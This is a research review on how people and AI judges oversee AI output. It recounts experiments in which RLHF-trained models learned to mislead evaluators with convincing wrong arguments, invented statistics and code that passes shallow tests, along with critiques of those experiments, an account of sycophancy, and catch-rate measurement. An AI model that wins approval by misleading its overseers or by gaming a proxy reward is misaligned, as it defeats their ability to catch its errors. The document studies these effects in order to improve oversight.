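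One of their tasks used QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the story and had three minutes per question. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

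For each task, the evaluators judged a small model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer. No evaluator saw the same question twice, and evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts.

The researchers tried two proxies for human approval on QuALITY. One was a task-specific reward model, trained on earlier human verdicts on answers and arguments. The other was a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This was close to the checking that students did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The APPS proxy's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and higher than the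 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

### More approval and more misses

Approval rose in all three setups, and correctness barely changed.

| | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
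| APPS | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. They calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 per setup, so the trained model could not look worse merely because it answered different questions correctly.

On QuALITY with the task-specific reward, the rise in approval understates how much worse the evaluators became, because misses raise approval while false alarms lower it, and both are wrong verdicts. Evaluators gave 6.0 more approvals and 15.6 more wrong verdicts per 100 answers. If correctness stayed exactly flat, that means 10.8 more misses and 4.8 more false alarms, so the evaluators had become worse at telling right from wrong as well as more trusting. Their error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers.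 For APPS, the same calculation gives about 14 more misses and no increase in false alarms.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. Evaluators also didn't put less effort into judging the trained model's work. On QuALITY they used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

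The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because an argument switched sides halfway or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics looked authoritative. Its wrong programs were harder to read and better at passing the kinds of tests people write. In one case, the original model's program was laid out clearly enough for evaluators to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program for the same problem passed all three tests the evaluators wrote, but only 32.6% of the full test suite, compared with 58.1% for the original model's program.

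The researchers also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct, then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On QuALITY, the training had rewarded correct answers regardless of the arguments for them, so the arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". A developer relying on approval would have missed the improvement.

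### The bugs in the training setup

The paper's larger claim was that this happens under a "standard RLHF pipeline", without anyone intending to produce a misleading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR 2026). They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copies of the trained QuALITY model each gave a single letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then read the code and found several problems.

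The reward model scored arguments about a story without access to the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–89% of them as insufficient. Training under these conditions can make the model more persuasive but not more accurate.

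The flaws in the APPS experiment were milder. The training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

They did rerun QuALITY with the general reward. With the original setup, the training reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and improved the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (their appendix gives 36% to 70%), and the reward rose too. They found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of correctness.

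This null result is limited because it covers only one of the three setups and no people judged the answers. A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 72% while the miss rate rises from 41% to 65%. Out of every 100 answers, the number of wrong ones falls from 50 to 28, but the number of wrong ones that people accept falls only from about 20 to 18. Only a human study could show whether anything like this happened.

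The bugs also don't fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues put the shortened stories back and hid the text from the reward model again, but kept the newer model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell. Their summary therefore goes too far in attributing the original pattern entirely to the missing text, since the choice of model or the instructions must have mattered too. They fairly reply that this only makes the original result look more fragile. But they counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed flat, and a run with flat accuracy could still have produced more convincing arguments.

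### The reply, and what remains of the study

Chandna and colleagues' LessWrong post includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. They say they deliberately used a flawed reward to imitate flawed human supervision, but never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They left out the story because real evaluators don't have time to check long texts, and because judges in earlier debate experiments could not read the full text either. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, though they agree that leading laboratories have the resources to use longer ones.

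The argument about hurried evaluators has some merit, but the evaluators in their study did have the story, though only for three minutes. The judges in one of the debate experiments they cite also had a tool that checked quotations against the text. And limited human attention doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper mentions none of these choices, which is slightly unfair because a table in its appendix lists what the reward model received, and the list doesn't include the story. But the paper doesn't mention that the stories were cut. The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. That is a more modest claim than saying the study shows what standard training does.

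The causal claim about ordinary RLHF is therefore in doubt, and the size of the effect on QuALITY is weak evidence of how far a well-built system would mislead people. The APPS result has fewer known flaws, but it depends on ten students and a reward the researchers designed by hand.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. They name no examples, but OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 may be one. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become excessively flattering.

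They haven't challenged the human verdicts either. Whatever made the trained models write as they did, people approved more of their answers and caught fewer of their mistakes. Seeing this took figures for approval, correctness and missed errors, which is a good reason for developers to report all three. The bugs are another reason, because a developer who sees approval climb while correctness stays near 50% on a two-option test has reason to look for the kind of fault that Chandna and colleagues found.

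Reporting correctness requires some questions with known answers, but perhaps not many. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an AI evaluator's verdicts at first became more accurate, but late in training its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. The collapse didn't happen when the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10%, or even 1%, of the questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends regularly checking how well the proxy score agrees with an independent measure of quality on a fixed set of tasks. If the agreement weakens while the proxy score rises, the score should be trusted less than it was at the start.

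Misses need a separate count because an overall accuracy figure can obscure them. *TRUER* (2026) examined a small mathematics model that earned a reward whenever its answer matched the most common one among its own attempts. Late in training, 82% of reward errors were rewards given to wrong answers. The reward still looked accurate overall because the many less common wrong answers correctly earned nothing.

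### A plausible explanation is enough

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training changed both the answers and the arguments for them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the explanations. Fourteen AI models judged 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The judges always saw the image, so they could check each answer against it.

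| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Explanations lowered the catch rate by 12.5 to 13.8 points, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifted: they became more willing to accept answers, but their average ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, and the catch and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, a plain justification would have raised accuracy from 75% to about 85%.

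Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive arguments. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly themselves, but the arguments still lowered their catch rate from 84% to 77%. The effect was largest among the open models, while two of the six proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, caught more errors with explanations than without. People may react differently from AI judges, though when Jain and colleagues' raters could read their assistant's reasoning, they also did worse on the items it got wrong.

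### Correcting scores for style

Developers sometimes try to remove this kind of bias by estimating how much length, formatting or emphatic language raises a score and subtracting that amount. Cai and colleagues' results suggest this would leave most of the problem in place.

They wrote persuasive arguments using 41 techniques, from flattery to threats, and had three AI models rate how much rhetoric each contained. Across the techniques, the correlation between the amount of rhetoric and the fall in the catch rate was 0.00. This alone is not decisive, because the techniques all lowered the catch rate by fairly similar amounts, between about 9 and 15 points. The plain justifications are better evidence, because they contained less rhetoric than any of the techniques and lowered the catch rate just as much on average. The instructions asked for 80 to 100 words in both cases, so length can't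 explain this.

Cai and colleagues also gave judges explanations written for a different question. These were about as fluent and easy to read as the plausible explanations, but they had the opposite effect, raising the catch rate to 74.5% and the false-alarm rate to 54.0%. The judges were evidently responding to whether the text supported the answer they were judging, which a correction for style doesn't measure.

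Such corrections can still help with other biases, such as the higher ratings that padded reviews received in Goldberg and colleagues' study. But a style-corrected approval rate still measures only approval, so it needs to be checked against correct answers. A more direct test is to show judges the same wrong answers with and without explanations and compare how often they catch the errors.

The remedy depends on the result of that comparison. If explanations have only made judges more willing to accept answers, stricter instructions may help. Telling ten of the AI judges to be conservative raised the share of wrong answers they rejected by a quarter, although one judge improved by 23 points and another got slightly worse. If judges have also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators apparently did on QuALITY with the task-specific reward, they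 need more time or better evidence, because stricter instructions would mostly lead them to reject more correct answers in exchange for accepting fewer wrong ones.

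## 416 raters and an AI assistant: average accuracy against errors caught

People may also accept more answers after an AI argues for them, as the AI judges did when they read plausible explanations. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help with 416 people in July and August 2026, measuring both average accuracy and how many of the AI's mistakes people caught.

### Answering with and without help

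The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Many questions resemble real oversight work. Raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Others tested cultural knowledge, fact-finding, logic, or the ability to tell which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

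Three people answered each question without help, and three others answered it with each kind of help. Shi and colleagues treated each group of three as a committee and took its most common answer.

For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw the answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each, so that they wouldn't just pick the one it was most confident in. For the second kind, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and had to do the remaining subtasks themselves. Gemini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer for raters to review. Both models are now outdated.

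Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because people can't correct an AI that makes no mistakes. Sonnet and Gemini were therefore wrong about a third of the time, which is probably much more often than in everyday use.

### Opportunity, risk and the correction rate

Each model also answered every question on its own, so Shi and colleagues could compare its answers with the committees'. These are the results for Sonnet and the unaided committees:

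| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | The committee's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right | The committee's accuracy on the other questions | 76% |
| Opportunity | Share of all questions that the committee got right and the AI got wrong | 12.7% |
| Risk | Share of all questions that the committee got wrong and the AI got right | 15.5% |
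| Ceiling | Accuracy of someone who always picks the correct source when there is one | 78.0% |

The ceiling is 78.0%, which is Sonnet's accuracy of 65.3% plus the opportunity of 12.7 percentage points. The unaided committees were slightly less accurate than Sonnet on average, at 62.5%, but they made different mistakes. If they had made exactly the same mistakes, the opportunity would have been zero, because people would have had nothing to add.

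The less accurate of two overseers can therefore be more useful. The unaided committees were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

A high correction rate isn't always good. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always contradicts the AI has a correction rate of 100% but is wrong whenever the AI is right. Rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. A low rate doesn't necessarily indicate over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice. Questions that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so the rate has to be compared with people's accuracy on the same questions without help.

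### Why accuracy barely moved

If the AI is right on a share *a* of the questions, then

committee accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (correction rate).

With candidate answers, committee accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. With subtasks, it rose to 64.5%. The next table splits these results by whether the model that gave the help had answered correctly on its own. It uses counts per 1,000 questions because they are easier to add up than the percentages Shi and colleagues report.

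| | Questions | Right, unaided | Right, with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers: Sonnet was right | 653 | 498 (76%) | 546 (84%) | +48 |
| Candidate answers: Sonnet was wrong | 347 | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) | −56 |
| **Candidate answers: all** | 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |
| Subtasks: Gemini was right | 634 | 493 (78%) | 565 (89%) | +72 |
| Subtasks: Gemini was wrong | 366 | 132 (36.2%) | 80 (21.8%) | −52 |
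| **Subtasks: all** | 1,000 | 625 | 645 | +20 |

Candidate answers made committees 7.3 points more accurate where Sonnet was right and 16.1 points less accurate where it was wrong. Sonnet was right on almost twice as many questions as it got wrong, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. With subtasks, the gain was larger than the loss, so average accuracy improved even though committees corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors.

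The accuracy someone could reach by always picking the correct source, AI or committee, was also lower when committees had seen the AI's candidate answers than when they were unaided. It fell from 78.0% to about 72% with Sonnet, and from 76.6% to about 71% with Gemini.

Committees may have become worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, or just more willing to agree with it. Averaging the correction rate and the accuracy when the AI is right gives a balanced accuracy, though only a rough one because some questions had more than two possible answers. It fell from about 57% to 52% with candidate answers, which suggests worse judgement. With subtasks it fell only from 57% to 55.5%, so greater willingness to agree could explain most of that change.

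The averages also combine very different datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. On FACTS, a set of 300 questions that usually need a web search, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped raters.

That is a loss of 79 questions on FACTS, compared with a net loss of about 32 across the whole study. Without FACTS, candidate answers would have raised average accuracy by about a point. The correction rate would still have fallen, because committees lost about 220 corrections in total and Sonnet got only about 56 of the FACTS questions wrong.

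### More unsafe plans got through

In one dataset, SafeAgentBench, committees judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. Unaided committees missed 10.3% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 18.8% for committees given candidate answers and 15.1% for those given subtasks. Committees with help were more accurate on safe plans, so their accuracy across all the dataset's test questions was only 2.1 and 0.6 points lower, respectively.

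Only 11 people provided the unaided ratings for this dataset, about 175 each. Another 21 people worked with candidate answers and 43 with subtasks. A few unusually cautious people among the 11 could account for much of the difference.

### How the help changed people's answers

Raters seem to have recognised which candidate answer Sonnet had ranked first, although they couldn't see the ranking. In the deception dataset, where the answer is yes or no, when Sonnet's first-ranked answer was wrong and its other candidate was right, raters who chose one of the two picked the correct one only 11% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

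The wording of the reasons probably revealed which answer Sonnet preferred. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The answer key labelled this deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's reason for calling the message honest described it as "truthful", while its reason for calling it deceptive began with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who read these reasons judged the message honest.

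With subtasks, people often had little left to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

Raters also made mistakes that they had not copied from the AI. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and ended up with a different wrong director.

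### Voting gained less from people who had help

On the cultural questions, the benefit of the help depends on whether one counts individuals or committees:

| Accuracy on cultural questions | Unaided | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | 60.2% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Committees of three | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Gain from voting (points) | 10.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

A vote removes mistakes that only one person makes. Raters who have seen similar suggestions are more likely to make the same mistake, so voting removes fewer of their mistakes. A developer who tested individual raters would report a gain of 7 to 9 points from the AI assistant, but one whose process already used committees would gain less than 2.

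### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that people were randomly assigned to them. They call their comparisons observational, and differences between the groups may explain some of the results. Sonnet provided all the candidate answers and Gemini all the subtasks, so the study also can't separate the effect of a method from that of a model.

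Another limitation is that the answers each model gave on its own were not the advice raters saw. The results show that the mistakes of committees with AI help overlapped more with the model's mistakes, but not how often a rater accepted a particular bad suggestion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a more direct method for studies that record people's first answers. For cases where someone's first answer differed from the AI's, it calculates how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

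Errors in the answer key affect the correction rate more than average accuracy. If the AI is right and the key is wrong, the question counts as an AI error, and people who agree with the AI appear to be over-relying on it. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the labels in each dataset to be correct. If 5% of the labels were wrong and Sonnet had answered all of those questions correctly, those questions would account for 50 of its 347 apparent errors per 1,000. In one likely example the researchers found, raters appeared to be wrong to follow the AI's verdict that an agent was suspicious, but the agent had leaked data.

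They also caught two problems in their own data that would have distorted the results. Because of older unaided ratings, FACTS had about seven unaided answers per question, compared with about three given with help. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the extra answers made the unaided condition look better and reversed the apparent effect of the help. On the cultural questions, their software had discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of answers given with subtasks. This difference alone produced most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset.

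### Other studies found smaller losses or none

An earlier experiment with a similar method found no fall in corrections. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The rise was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. People had answered so few questions correctly without help that their accuracy had little room to fall.

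People can also rely on AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time.

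The form of the help also matters. When Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers only search results and quoted evidence, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, accuracy did not change significantly (61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it), but fact-checkers who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did worse. An assistant can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence, so people who see only the evidence may still reach the right one.

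### Law students reviewing court cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that gave both verdicts and evidence. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt-collection case.

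The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended a verdict and quoted the relevant passages, with links to the original pages. Averaged over seven requirements, unaided students were correct about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. Students with the assistant were also 25.9% faster.

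Students with the assistant also caught more of the serious defects. They caught 9 of the 11 that should have led the court to refuse judgment, while unaided students caught 8. Of the 18 that should have reduced the amount awarded, they caught 17 and unaided students caught 11. These numbers are small. Also, if a student ran out of time, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, which may have added misses for the unaided group, who were slower.

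Even here, when the assistant was wrong, students with help were right slightly less often than unaided students would have been. But they still caught most of its errors, and they gained much more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

Several differences could explain why this went better than the study by Shi and colleagues. The assistant was right far more often, the students had 80 minutes of training, and they could check most recommendations by reading a highlighted passage. Finding a date or an address is rarely enough to tell whether a message is deceptive. The students had ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might check the assistant's recommendations less carefully.

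### An AI that gets worse without warning

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when an AI stops being reliable. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, its recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0%.

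The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, that 58% is also their correction rate. Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and they were right more often before seeing it than after. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the recordings alone don't explain the decline.

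Shi and colleagues suggest that asking people for their own judgement first might preserve corrections. Schlicker and colleagues had expected this to help, but in the last block, the final answers of physicians who answered first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so they may have blamed themselves for the disagreements.

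Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block, so the drop there may not be due only to the bad advice. A real malfunction would probably be less extreme than one that makes the AI always wrong.

### If the AI is usually right

A court or hospital might reasonably care only about how many final decisions are correct. If the AI is usually right, losing a few corrections may be a small price for avoiding many human mistakes. Suppose candidate answers always had the effects that Shi and colleagues measured, a gain of 7.3 points where the AI is right and a loss of 16.1 where it is wrong. The change in average accuracy then depends on how often the AI is right:

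| The AI is right on | Change in people's accuracy | AI errors corrected per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | −0.8 points | 127 → 71 |
| 80% | +2.6 points | 73 → 41 |
| 95% | +6.1 points | 18 → 10 |

The break-even point is about 69%. At 95%, people would correct 8 fewer AI errors per 1,000 questions but make 69 fewer mistakes on questions the AI got right. If all mistakes are equally serious and a person has to make every decision, the help is clearly worthwhile.

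But in that example, people with help would be right only about 80% of the time, and the AI alone 95%. If average accuracy is all that matters, the AI should make most of the decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. Their participants gave too little weight to the AI's confident predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction raised accuracy significantly when they had to decide every case, but added almost nothing when they decided only the uncertain ones.

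Jain and colleagues also got their best result by dividing the work between people and the AI. When people judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people saw the AI's evidence. Some of the last gain may have come from practice, since many of the raters had taken part in earlier rounds. The AI was often wrong on the sentences that people judged, so they had more errors to correct.

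Dividing the work succeeds only if the AI's confidence is low when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the best rule for each, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. On the three datasets about unsafe plans, deception and suspicious agents, three of their methods missed the same 59% of the corrections that people could have made, compared with 3–4% on the other datasets. The AI was often confidently wrong about safety, so people's corrections were especially hard to replace on those three datasets.

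Average accuracy is also a poor measure when reviewers are meant to catch the AI's mistakes. Mistakes they approve can feed back into the AI's training, and approving an unsafe plan can do far more harm than refusing a safe one. An AI that is usually right may also become less accurate, as in the heart-sound trial, where most physicians didn't notice.

Measuring the correction rate gets harder as AI improves. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors in 1,000 questions. With 50 errors per group, the margin of error on the difference between two correction rates is about 17 points, so a fall from 37% to 21% might not be statistically significant. Developers would have to collect many more reviews or plant errors in the AI's answers.

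## Airport baggage screening: planted threats, rare targets and the cost of a miss

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day, and almost none of the bags contain a bomb or a gun. A manager who waited for real threats might never learn how many a particular screener would catch. Airports have long had this problem, and AI developers face it when a model is nearly always right. Many airports therefore plant fictional threats for screeners to find.

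### Fictional weapons in real bags

Threat image projection (TIP) merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener flags the threat, and the screener gets feedback. Over many bags, this gives a catch rate for each screener. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they screen bags again.

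TIP also changes the work it measures. Airports use it partly to keep screeners alert by showing them threats more often, so a screener might catch fewer real threats with TIP switched off.

At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022) asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 of the X-ray images containing these threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic because the threat sat at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

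Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the researchers think TIP overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. They consider it more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on TIP also do better on a certification test. The 34% is uncertain, since screeners rarely see real bombs and may not know what a realistic one looks like. The same doubts about realism apply to bugs planted in code.

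A catch rate from TIP, like any catch rate, needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate. Airports can estimate false alarms easily because almost every ordinary bag that screeners stop for a suspected bomb or gun is harmless. But a flagged answer in ordinary AI output may really be wrong, so developers also need reference answers for a sample of the items they didn't plant.

### When people recognise the test

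The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies. Its report *Aviation Security* (2016) describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, manages the library of planted threat images it uses for Threat Image Projection (TIP). If officers nearly always recognise an image, the TSA may replace it with a harder one. This keeps the test useful, but the average catch rate could then fall without any officer getting worse. The national data were also incomplete, because nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results in 2013.

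The TSA also runs about 6,500 tests a year in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local staff normally ran them. Officers did worse when the contractor ran the tests, so the earlier results had probably overstated their performance. TSA officials suspected that some local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport, for example, struggled to find testers whom its officers wouldn't recognise. After the TSA discussed the results with the airports, the gap between local and contractor results narrowed.

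AI developers who plant errors in live work could have the same problem. If reviewers learn to recognize planted errors, they may catch nearly all of them and still miss ordinary ones.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to search for targets in pictures somewhat like X-ray images of bags. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. The researchers suggested that after many correct "nothing there" answers, people began to stop searching too soon.

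Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, thought people might be seeing many of these targets but pressing the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Each person saw 1,400 pictures, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% contained a tool. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

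| Share of tools missed | 50% contain a tool | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to correct an answer | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction key, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Participants with the correction key initially missed about as many tools as the others, but then corrected most of their misses of the rarest tools. Even those without the key slowed down after a miss, though nobody told them they had made a mistake, apparently because they noticed the tool just after pressing "no".

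Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves, but their data are too limited to establish this. The rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, each of whom saw only 20 tools in the 2% block, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

Slips are also more likely in fast work. Participants took less than three seconds per picture on average. Airport screeners take about three to five seconds per bag, so slips may matter there too. If someone approves a bad program after reading it for 20 minutes, the cause probably isn't a slip. Approving an AI agent's commands is closer to the experiment in pace, and a short delay before each command runs would give people a chance to take back an approval.

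Later work suggests that slips are only part of the explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. If hasty key presses caused most misses, slowing people down should have helped. Fleck and Mitroff reply that people may have spent the extra time waiting instead of searching.

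In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded that they missed rare targets mainly because their attention drifted. Drifting attention could also help explain why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, although habit and tiredness could have had the same effect.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

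Signal detection theory, mentioned at the start of the report, gives formulas for sensitivity and the criterion. Suppose that every item leaves an overseer with some level of suspicion. Wrong items look more suspicious on average, but some correct items look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer says "error" whenever suspicion passes a certain point, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d'*, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong items and for correct ones, measured in standard deviations:

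*d'* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The criterion's position is

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A positive *c* means that the overseer is reluctant to flag items, and a negative one means that they flag readily. Here are three reviewers who each check 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong:

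| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d'* | *c* | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer B | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 | 35 | about 48 |
| The overseer from the opening example | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 40 | 95 |
| Reviewer A | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 45 | 190 |

All three reviewers are about equally good at telling wrong answers from correct ones. If an AI critic made the middle reviewer more suspicious of everything, that reviewer could end up with the same results as reviewer A. The developer could then truthfully report that the catch rate had risen from 80% to 90%, but the reviewer would have caught five more errors while raising 95 more false alarms, and would be no better at recognising errors.

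Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, produced such a shift in working screeners. They asked 31 screeners to inspect some bags as they would at work, and to approve others only if they could recognise every object inside as harmless. The researchers excluded from the analysis ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the other 21, the hit rate for threats familiar from training rose from 79% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 25%.

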